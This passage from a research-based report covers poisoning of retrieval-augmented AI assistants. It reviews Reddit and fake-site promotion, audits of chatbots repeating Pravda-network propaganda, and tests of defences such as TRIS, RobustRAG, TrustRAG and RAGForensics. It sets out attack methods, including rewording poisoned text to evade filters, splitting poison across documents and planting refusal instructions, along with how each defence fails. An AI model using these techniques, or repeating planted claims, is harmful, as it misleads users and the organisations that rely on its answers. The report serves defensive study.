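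They then classified each cited site by how hard it would be for an outsider to place text there. Social platforms and self-published sites have a low barrier, news media and companies a medium one, and universities and governments a high one. The parties' own sites formed a separate category.

Low-barrier sites made up 12.9% of Gemini's citations for the US questions and 17.2% for the Japanese ones, but at most 0.1% of GPT-5's for either country. GPT-5 mostly cited the parties themselves (67.2% and 83.1%). For the US questions, Claude mostly cited medium-barrier sites (59.3%). Telling the assistant about the user's political views and knowledge made almost no difference.

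Mochizuki and Noguchi also conclude that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties, because answers about them cite fewer of the parties' own pages. The evidence for this is weaker. In the US, the only ruling party was the Republican Party, so the result could reflect something particular to that party. And in GPT-5's answers about the Republicans, about two-thirds of the citations were to academic, government or rival parties' sites, which an outsider can't easily edit.

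The study measured the opportunity for poisoning. The researchers did not look for malicious content or test an attack, and a citation to a site that anyone can edit doesn't mean that somebody has planted text there. Answers tended to follow low-barrier sources less closely than the parties' own pages, so the share of citations may overstate how much an attacker could change the answers.

### Promotion on public forums

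In June 2026, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported that a 13-word comment could change an AI-generated answer. The story was based on *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). Deep-research agents run many web searches and combine the results into a report with citations. The researchers found that for many subjects, differently worded questions lead these agents to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that the public can edit.

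Researchers tested three open-source agents on 176 questions about 11 subjects. To avoid publishing anything false, they altered the search results before the agents received them. In one case, they added a recommendation for an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas.

When about 13 words were added to a single page, the altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. The finished report named the invented business or product in 38% to 51% of those runs, or 22% to 37% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of all reports, but its results table shows that this range covers only runs in which the agent received the text.

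The researchers could not attack OpenAI's or Google's agents without putting false text on the real web. But they found that 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent led to pages written by users, so attackers have an opportunity to poison that agent's sources too.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums about supplements said that promoters were already trying this. 404 Media describes one suspected case, in which somebody posted screenshots from a health app with a question about cholesterol, then added a link to the app after others replied. A moderator deleted the thread, believing that the app's makers had written the post and used bots to comment on it. The case is fairly good evidence of covert advertising but weaker evidence of poisoning, because the advertiser may have been aiming at human readers and nobody showed that an assistant had repeated the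 recommendation.

Other evidence from 2026 shows that the method works, but not how often people use it. The security company Lasso built a health website that falsely presented colloidal silver as a scientifically supported treatment. Its researcher Eliya Saban told CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) that one model promoted the claim in 98% of runs when the site used the most effective combination of writing techniques, even though the search also returned ten legitimate sources. Four of the five models tested were susceptible to at least one technique. Lasso knew of no confirmed case of anyone using the method to spread health disinformation in the setting it tested.

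Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on Chinese state television in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features. The insider used special software to generate more than ten fake articles about the wristband, and within days two AI models ranked it highly. The existence of such software suggests there is a market for manipulating AI answers.

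### Audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that look like local news outlets and repeat pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted nearly 300 active sites, which published 6.3 million articles in 2025. It argues that the volume makes chatbots more likely to repeat the claims, either because developers train models on the articles or because the chatbots find them through search (only the second is RAG poisoning).

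In its best-known audit, from March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*).

A newer NewsGuard audit, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), tested only the free version of Claude, using ten false pro-Russian claims in late April 2026. The audit used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt meant to produce propaganda. Claude repeated the claim in three of the 20 answers to neutral and leading questions (15%) and in two of the ten answers to malicious prompts. It supported the claims with links to the state broadcaster RT and three Pravda sites.

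In NewsGuard's audit, Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources in three of 20 answers. NewsGuard calls this a sharp increase, because Claude had done so in only 4% of comparable answers in seven earlier audits. But three out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%, and the questions differed from those in earlier audits because they were based on claims that had spread since January 2026. The result justifies another test with more questions.

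NewsGuard also audits false news claims in general, and those figures are easy to confuse with the Pravda ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false claims rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Part of the rise may be because chatbots declined more news questions in 2024 and so had fewer chances to repeat false claims. In January 2026 the figure was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

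In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the peer-reviewed reply to the March 2025 audit, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far lower rates. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

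The citations depended heavily on the prompt. The percentages below follow from the 32 answers that each prompt received.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three on broad, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five from the NewsGuard audit | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Five matching obscure stories on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Almost all of these citations came from Copilot, so they are weak evidence about the other chatbots. Only four of the 34 answers used the Pravda site to support the false claim. But about a third of the rest presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make an invented story look like a genuine dispute.

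### Why the rates range from 5% to 71%

The Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage for its study *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test. The researchers' software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers matched Kremlin narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version of events in this test, although a Claude model had repeated contested or false claims in most of the answers about neglected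 subjects.

The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and found that almost a fifth of answers cited sources the institute attributed to the Russian state.

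| Study | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, from widely debunked to obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 10 pro-Russian claims, neutral and leading questions | 15% repeated the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | claims from one sanctioned organisation | about 17% supported the claims |
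| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | subjects with little mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated contested or false claims |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |
| ISD | questions about the war, some biased towards Russia | almost 20% cited Russian state-attributed sources |

Some of the variation comes from scoring. An answer can cite a propaganda site in order to refute it, and a "contested" claim may not be false. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard's March 2025 audit counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, which prevents other researchers from repeating the audit.

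The choice of questions probably matters more. Suppose a chatbot repeats a planted claim in 70% of its answers about neglected subjects and 1% of its answers about everything else. An audit that used only questions about neglected subjects would find a rate of 70%. If one question in ten were about a neglected subject, the audit would find a rate of about 8%. If one in a thousand of ordinary users' questions were about such subjects, those users would see the claim in just over 1% of answers.

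Very small question sets make it harder to estimate how often chatbots repeat false claims. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether a Moldovan politician had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six repeated the invented story, The Decoder reported, but a 60% rate on one question can't be generalized to others.

An organisation that asks unusual questions may face more risk than a low average suggests. If the retailer's purchasing manager asks about a small foreign supplier, most of what the assistant finds may come from the supplier itself. An attacker can also choose which question to target, and has reason to pick one that few reliable sources answer.

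### Gaps in coverage and deliberate planting

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that made it. The researchers see little evidence that the network has "groomed" chatbots by flooding the web. They argue that if it had, Pravda sites should appear in answers to many kinds of question, including those about widely debunked claims.

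This is a good argument against the idea that the network has corrupted chatbots' answers in general, but a less persuasive one against the idea that somebody is manipulating them. A gap explains why the retriever returned a Pravda article, but somebody still wrote the article, so a gap and manipulation can both be involved. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create gaps on purpose, for example by inventing an event that no newspaper would have reason to cover.

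It is harder to establish whether propagandists write the articles for chatbots, search engines or human readers. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* says that leaked documents, including 73 that Bloomberg reviewed in June 2026 from a sanctioned Moscow firm, show influence campaigns turning their attention to the sources that AI systems use. Such plans are evidence of intent, but a firm that sells influence has reason to exaggerate what it can do. ISD says that researchers lack the data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

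Marc Faddoul, director of the non-profit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the Pravda network could push its sites up in search results, because search engines rank pages partly by the links pointing to them.

### Jokes, hoaxes and mistakes

Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The system retrieved a false claim and repeated it, as it would in a poisoning attack. But the person who wrote the joke was not trying to influence an AI system, so counting this as an attack would inflate the number of attackers.

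Hoaxes are harder to classify as poisoning attempts. One editor wrote hundreds of invented articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, and they went unnoticed for over a decade until 2022. The editor meant to deceive, but most of the articles are older than AI search, so they can't have been written to change its answers. An assistant that repeated one today would still be giving a false answer.

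Some errors come from the model even when the source is correct. In the April 2026 audit, Claude said that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying trying to cross the river Tisza. It cited an RT article and a Pravda site from the network that had spread the figure. The RT article reported 45 deaths in total, which was accurate at the time. An investigator who looked only at the list of sources might have blamed both sources for the false figure.

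If Google blocks the glue joke, its author has no reason to write another, but a marketer whose page has disappeared from an assistant's answers will probably publish a new one.

### Cases inside organisations

There is much less public evidence of poisoning inside organisations. Microsoft's 50 prompts, the Pravda audits and the moderators' complaints all concern email links or public websites. None documents an attacker who altered a company's own knowledge base and caused a loss. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider extract private files by sending an email.

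Such attacks may be rare. An insider who can edit the retailer's refund policy can probably also copy its customer list, which is easier to sell. Criminals already have reliable ways to steal money, whereas a poisoned document works only if the right person asks the right question and acts on the answer.

Organisations would find these attacks hard to notice. A false answer looks like an ordinary AI mistake, and staff may correct it without asking where it came from. Lawfare describes false claims in chatbot answers as essentially untraceable, because the conversations are private and leave no public post for anyone to flag. A company's internal assistant has the same problem unless it records which passages it retrieved for each answer.

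An organisation that discovers an attack may have no duty to report it, because data-breach laws mainly concern personal information. If a forged policy led a retailer to pay refunds it didn't owe, the retailer could often handle the loss internally. Disclosing it would embarrass the company and might encourage imitators.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these explanations matter. Suppose attackers poisoned systems at 100 organisations in a year, one in ten victims noticed, and one in ten of those went public. On average, one case would become public, and there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none did. With 1,000 victims, about ten cases should become public. If these guesses are roughly right, a lack of public cases would make thousands of successful attacks unlikely, but would be consistent with either none or several dozen.

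## Tests of defences

An organisation can try to stop poisoning at entry, at retrieval, at adoption, or before anyone acts on the output. Researchers have mostly tested defences at retrieval and adoption, because they can add a filter in a laboratory more easily than they can imitate a company's staff and permissions. Many tests use PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack that plants five texts per question, so a good result may show only that a defence stops an old and fairly conspicuous attack.

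### Keeping poisoned documents out

The retailer could let only two managers edit its refund policy, record every change, and require each manager to approve the other's edits before the assistant can search the new version. These controls (write permissions, provenance and review) could stop the forged policy before it reached the retriever or the model.

No published study seems to have measured how many poisoning attempts would be stopped by controlling what enters the knowledge base. *DenialRAG* (2026), for example, describes tests of a single-document attack against five common defences, but all five act after the document has entered.

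If entry controls blocked 90% of attempts, the expected damage per attempt would fall by about 90%, whichever retriever and model the retailer used. But a reviewer who would notice a 180-day refund period might approve an accurate but one-sided page about a payment provider. Write permissions also do little to protect sources that outsiders can write to by design, such as the web or a mailbox.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

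Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a filter that sits between the retriever and the language model. It has three layers:

- The first layer turns the retrieved passages into vectors with a second embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- The second compares the question with the opening words of each passage and discards near copies, because PoisonedRAG's texts begin by repeating the question.
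- The third has a language model answer the question from its own knowledge, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

By default, the third layer runs only when the first two disagree. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this arrangement against black-box PoisonedRAG with 100 questions from each of three datasets. The retriever returned 50 passages, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

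| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers, no attack or defence | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct answers under attack, no defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

The first two layers added about 12 milliseconds per question. The second layer provided nearly all of the benefit, and on its own it cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. TRIS worked so well largely because this attack leaves an obvious mark at the start of every text.

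An attacker can easily remove that mark by rewording the repeated question. When the researchers did this, the retriever still returned an average of 4.97 of the five poisoned texts, and the second layer caught almost none of them. With the first two layers running, attack success on Natural Questions was 32%, compared with 45% without a defence. Running the third layer on every question reduced attack success to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

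White-box attacks, which tune the poisoned text to the retriever, were also harder to stop. They succeeded about 74% of the time without a defence, 53% with the first two layers, and 28% with the first and third.

Bin Munir and colleagues give no overall false-alarm rate, but one can be estimated from their figures. In the test with reworded texts on Natural Questions, the first two layers removed about 17 of the 50 passages, and only about 2.5 of those were poisoned. The layers therefore removed half the poisoned passages and about a third of the genuine ones. On HotpotQA, they removed about 27% of the genuine passages. Such losses may do little harm when many passages repeat the same fact, but they could be serious if only one passage contains the fact needed, such as a refund policy.

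TRIS also failed when the system retrieved five passages instead of 50. Attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time, and at most 17% of answers were correct. Bin Munir and colleagues blame the first layer, because clustering is unreliable with so few passages. TRIS probably also failed because, when it rejects every passage, it logs a warning and passes them all to the model. In this test, the five planted texts could fill all five places.

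The third layer can't help with facts the model doesn't know. In a test on ten questions about recent events, it produced no verdict on any of them. It discarded no genuine passages, and the first two layers removed all 30 poisoned ones, but those apparently still carried the obvious mark. Only the first layer would be left to catch a reworded forgery about a private fact such as the refund period.

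### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much any one document can influence the answer, rather than trying to identify the poisoned document as a filter does. The model answers separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and RobustRAG then combines the answers.

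The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. In the retailer's knowledge base, the five documents most relevant to a refund question might give 30, 14, 30, 30 and 30 days, in order of rank. The second is an old policy that nobody deleted. The vote is four to one for 30 days.

Each document the attacker plants takes a place in the top five and pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. If *k*′ is the number of planted documents, the leading answer among the remaining genuine documents is certain to win when

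votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > *k*′

| Planted documents | Genuine votes that remain | Lead | Is "30 days" certain to win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three for 30 days, one for 14 | 2 | yes, because 2 > 1 |
| 2 | two for 30 days, one for 14 | 1 | no, two planted votes for 14 days would win 3–2 |

If all five genuine documents had said 30 days, the answer would have survived two planted documents but not three. The guarantee is called *certified* because it holds whatever the planted documents contain, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. Ordinary tests can't show this, because someone may later invent a better attack.

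Free-text answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "30 days" and "within a month", can mean nearly the same thing. RobustRAG therefore counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes its final answer using only the common keywords.

To certify a question, the researchers work out which keywords the attacker could add to or keep off the final list. They generate an answer for every possible combination of these keywords and use the worst one. If there are too many combinations to check, they count the question as unprotected.

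Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. The main tests allowed an attacker to plant one passage among ten. Its certified accuracy, the share of questions for which no attacker within that limit could prevent a correct answer, was 38%. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and planted instructions from over 90% to about 10%.

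RobustRAG's main drawback is computing time. In Bin Munir and colleagues' comparison, it needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, while TRIS normally needed one. RobustRAG can also lose accuracy on questions that combine facts from several documents, because the model never processes those documents together. Putting more passages in each group reduces this problem but leaves fewer votes, so each planted document has more influence.

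Its measured accuracy varies widely with the settings. Bin Munir and colleagues tested their simplified version on HotpotQA questions under attack. It answered 5% correctly in one test and 53% in a smaller repeat, and they couldn't explain the difference. After tuning, it answered 67% correctly and the attack success rate was 3%, but that test used only 30 questions.

### Comparing defences on the same attacks

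In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against seven defences. The table shows attack success for five of the attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Planted instructions | CorruptRAG, first version | CorruptRAG, second version | Planted instruction to refuse |
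|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 93% | 96% | 83% | 88% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 53% | 62% | 7% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 59% | 69% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 25% | 26% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 1% |

The perplexity filter looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability. It made almost no difference, probably because language models wrote many of the poisoned texts, which are at least as fluent as ordinary web pages. InstructRAG tells the model to examine the passages critically, and AstuteRAG has it compare them with its own knowledge. Both worked well against refusals but much less well against false answers, while the reverse was true of RobustRAG.

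TrustRAG was the most effective defence. It filters out suspicious passages, then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and what it learned in training. Under these five attacks, the model answered 68% to 75% of questions correctly with TrustRAG, compared with 39% to 46% with RobustRAG.

That result probably depends on the questions being about public facts. In the PoisonedRAG test, nearly all the retrieved texts in the prompt were planted, so most of TrustRAG's correct answers must have come from the model's training. If asked about the retailer's refund period, TrustRAG could at best reject the forged policy and give no answer.

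Attacks also succeeded much less often when Zhang and colleagues added genuine texts to each knowledge base that gave the correct answer in words close to the question. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of extra texts and to 3% with a large number. With the same additions, the success rate of the second version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. A company could similarly repeat important rules in several approved documents, although it would have to update them all together.

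### Detecting poison and tracing it

Other methods detect a poisoned answer or find the text that caused it.

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) built RevPRAG, a detector that examines a language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. They collected activations from correct and poisoned answers and trained a small neural network to tell the two apart. The detector worked about as well when one of five texts was poisoned as when all five were.

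*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a defence that checks the retrieved passages before the model answers. TRACE calculates which words in each passage most strongly push the model towards an answer. If the same influential words recur across passages, it raises an alarm and lists them. The listed words included part of the attacker's false answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and over 70% of the time on HotpotQA.

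*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. The system retrieves the five most relevant texts and uses a language model to check whether each one encourages that answer. It removes those that do, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until it has five texts that don't.

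| | RevPRAG | TRACE, balanced setting | RAGForensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | as the model answers | before the model answers | after a report |
| What it flags | an answer | a set of passages | individual texts |
| Poison caught | 96–99.9% | over 80% | 97–100% |
| False alarms | 0.1–7.5% | about 13% | 0.4–2.7% |
| Added time | about 2 milliseconds | not reported for this setting | about 5–17 seconds |
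| Needs the model's internal values | yes | yes | no |

All three methods were tested against PoisonedRAG. RevPRAG was also tested against two other attacks, and RAGForensics against planted instructions. Chen and colleagues timed RAGForensics on three small models. On the same models, TRACE took 1 to 9 seconds at its most sensitive setting.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If 60 of the retailer's 5,000 monthly answers were poisoned, a detector that caught 98% of them would find 59. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 49 good answers. At 7.5%, it would flag about 370, and staff might start to ignore its warnings.

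Tan and colleagues trained RevPRAG to separate poisoned answers from correct ones, so their results don't show how it would classify an ordinary wrong answer. RevPRAG needs access to the model's internal values, which companies that use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have. Tan and colleagues tested it on older models with at most 13 billion parameters.

TRACE raised a false alarm 39% of the time when at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. Adding more genuine documents, which protected the systems in the 2025 benchmark, could therefore make TRACE less useful. TRACE would also tend to miss an attack that plants only one document, because even its most sensitive setting requires the suspicious words to appear in at least three passages.

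When Zhang and colleagues tried to deceive RAGForensics, it missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned texts. But *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), a later paper by Zhang, Xin and colleagues that shares several authors with the first, reports that RAGForensics fails when attackers disguise the link between a poisoned text and the false answer. Its replacement, RAGOrigin, also considers how highly each text ranks and how much it influences the model. The researchers report high accuracy against 15 attacks.

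Both tracing methods depend on honest reports of wrong answers. RAGForensics prompts the language model to judge only whether a text encourages the reported answer, not whether the text is true. An attacker could therefore report the correct answer, "30 days", as wrong, and the system might remove the genuine refund policy. A member of staff should confirm the error before deleting anything.

Some wrong answers are not caused by poisoning. RAGForensics tests for this by removing the suspect texts and running the question again. If the wrong answer returns, the system classifies it as the model's own error.

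### Removing every copy

Tracing usually finds the chunk behind one wrong answer. The document containing that chunk may have other chunks that mislead the assistant about other questions, and whoever planted it may have planted other documents. The retailer would need provenance records to identify the document and everything else its author had changed.

The document may also have left copies in places RAGForensics doesn't search, such as stored vectors, the keyword index, cached answers, backups and the assistant's memory notes. Employees may have pasted the false answer into their own documents. Copilot could repeat a deleted report for a short time even when its index worked as intended, so deleting the original doesn't prove that the poison is gone.

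To clean up cautiously, staff would first block the poisoned document from retrieval, then delete its chunks and vectors, rebuild the index and clear the cache. They would then search saved files for the false claim and ask the original question again in several ways. They should also check which text the assistant retrieves, because it may answer correctly even while a poisoned chunk is still in its prompt. No study appears to have measured how often such a clean-up misses a copy.

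### New errors and misleading scores

A defence can prevent some false answers and cause others. Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured both effects in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They ran each question four times, once for each combination of poison or no poison and defence or no defence. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions.

With one planted text per HotpotQA question, the researchers' version of TrustRAG reduced the number of responses supporting the attacker's false answer from 35 to 11, according to a language model used as a judge. The number of responses containing the false answer did not change, because the defence removed it from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. When the researchers read these 40 responses, they found 16 real improvements and six new errors. In the other 14 responses where the false answer newly appeared, the model mentioned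 it in order to question or reject it.

However, the judge could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers to 200 HotpotQA questions with no poison were correct. TrustRAG may therefore avoid some false answers by giving vague ones, which would do a help desk more harm than good.

Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased support for the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. *Poisoned Playbooks* reported much better results from asking a security agent to separate the claims it could check from those it couldn't, but that agent had source code to check against.

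### When poisoned documents are in the majority

Xiang and colleagues state plainly that RobustRAG needs useful genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones. Dahal and Xiong tested what happens when they don't. With their version of RobustRAG and one planted text per question, 38% of the HotpotQA answers and 23% of the Natural Questions answers supported the false claim. With five planted texts, the figures rose to 71% and 57%. (These percentages leave out answers that the judge found unclear.)

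Detectors based on retrieval scores look for a passage whose score stands out from the rest. On HotpotQA, two such detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted text, but none of the 96 that used five, because no passage stands out when all of them are poisoned.

If only one genuine document states a fact, an attacker can tie the vote with a single forgery. For example, if the system retrieves the genuine refund policy, one forged policy and three passages that don't mention the refund period, the vote is one to one. Many company facts probably have only one source, and a voting system can't protect them unless the company adds more genuine documents.

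TRIS may also have trouble with single-document attacks, but its tests don't show whether it does. With one planted text among 50 passages, PoisonedRAG never succeeded even without a defence, so TRIS had no successful attacks to stop. ToxicRAG is one of the strongest single-document attacks, but Lu and colleagues left controlled tests of defences against it to later work.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) warns that attackers may also write their texts to evade a particular filter. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues more generally that a filter that examines only the text relies on information the attacker controls.

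### Poison spread across several documents

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) studies an attack that splits its support for a false claim across five documents. About four-fifths of each document is ordinary background. No single document has to be persuasive, because the attack relies on the model seeing several of them together.

They tested 108 configurations with the same datasets, types of retriever and language models as the earlier study of 432 configurations. Each poisoned document in the earlier study stated its claim more directly. The table shows by how many percentage points, on average, each change to the system shifted attack success.

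| Change in the system | Direct poisoning | Spread across documents |
|---|---|---|
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −14.3 | −6.4 |
| Second database, clean | −4.4 | −8.4 |
| Poison in the second database too | +6.2 | +11.0 |
| Five passages instead of two | not among the five largest effects | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | +8.8 |

A better retriever helped less than half as much as it had against direct poisoning, while a clean second database helped nearly twice as much. When the attacker poisoned both databases, however, the system did 2.6 points worse than with a single poisoned one, so a second source is useful only if the attacker can't write to it.

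Pereira and colleagues conclude that the attack is hard to detect by inspecting documents one at a time. They base this on their own scoring system, which gives the most points to sentences that state the false claim outright. The attack is designed to avoid such sentences, so a low score was almost guaranteed. They didn't test TRIS, TrustRAG or any other published filter.

Nobody seems to have tested answering from each document separately as a defence against this attack. It might work well, since each document gives only weak support on its own, but it might equally fail if all five reached the prompt and formed a majority.

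Attacks that depend on combining documents may still be hard to carry out. In a separate experiment, Dahal and Xiong planted passages meant to produce a false answer only when the model combined them with genuine evidence. Of 311 attempts with Llama 3 8B, 27 produced the false answer, but only seven of those needed both the planted passage and the genuine evidence. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, none did.

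### What an organisation can do now

These measures have experimental support, mostly from tests on public questions:

- Add approved documents that answer the most important questions directly, and keep them consistent with each other.
- Check high-stakes answers against a second source that has different editors.
- Use a quick filter to remove crude poison, after testing it with the number of passages the system actually retrieves.
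- Answer from each document separately when there are several independent sources and a delay is acceptable.
- Balance the evidence on contested questions, or score the credibility of sources where documents build on one another.
- Trace reported errors to the texts that caused them, with a person approving any deletion.

The tests also give good reasons not to rely on perplexity filters, general warnings in the prompt or detectors based only on retrieval scores.

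Other measures rest on established security principles, without a measured effect on RAG poisoning:

- Restrict who can edit the documents that control payments, access or safety, and have a second person approve changes.
- Record the source and editor of every document, and which passages the assistant retrieved for each answer.
- Keep material from outsiders separate from official policy.
- Maintain a list of every place that stores copies of a document, and practise removing one.
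- Require a person's approval before the assistant pays money, sends out private data or changes a security setting.

For the retailer's refund policy, the untested measures should come first. The policy may be the only genuine source, in which case voting would not work and the model would have nothing to check a forgery against. Restricting who can edit one file takes little effort, and a limit on automatic refunds would reduce the loss even if every other defence failed.

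Before adding a filter, the retailer could use Dahal and Xiong's method on a test version of the assistant. Staff would ask the same questions with and without a forged policy, and with and without the filter. They would then count the false answers the filter prevented, those it introduced and the correct answers it lost.
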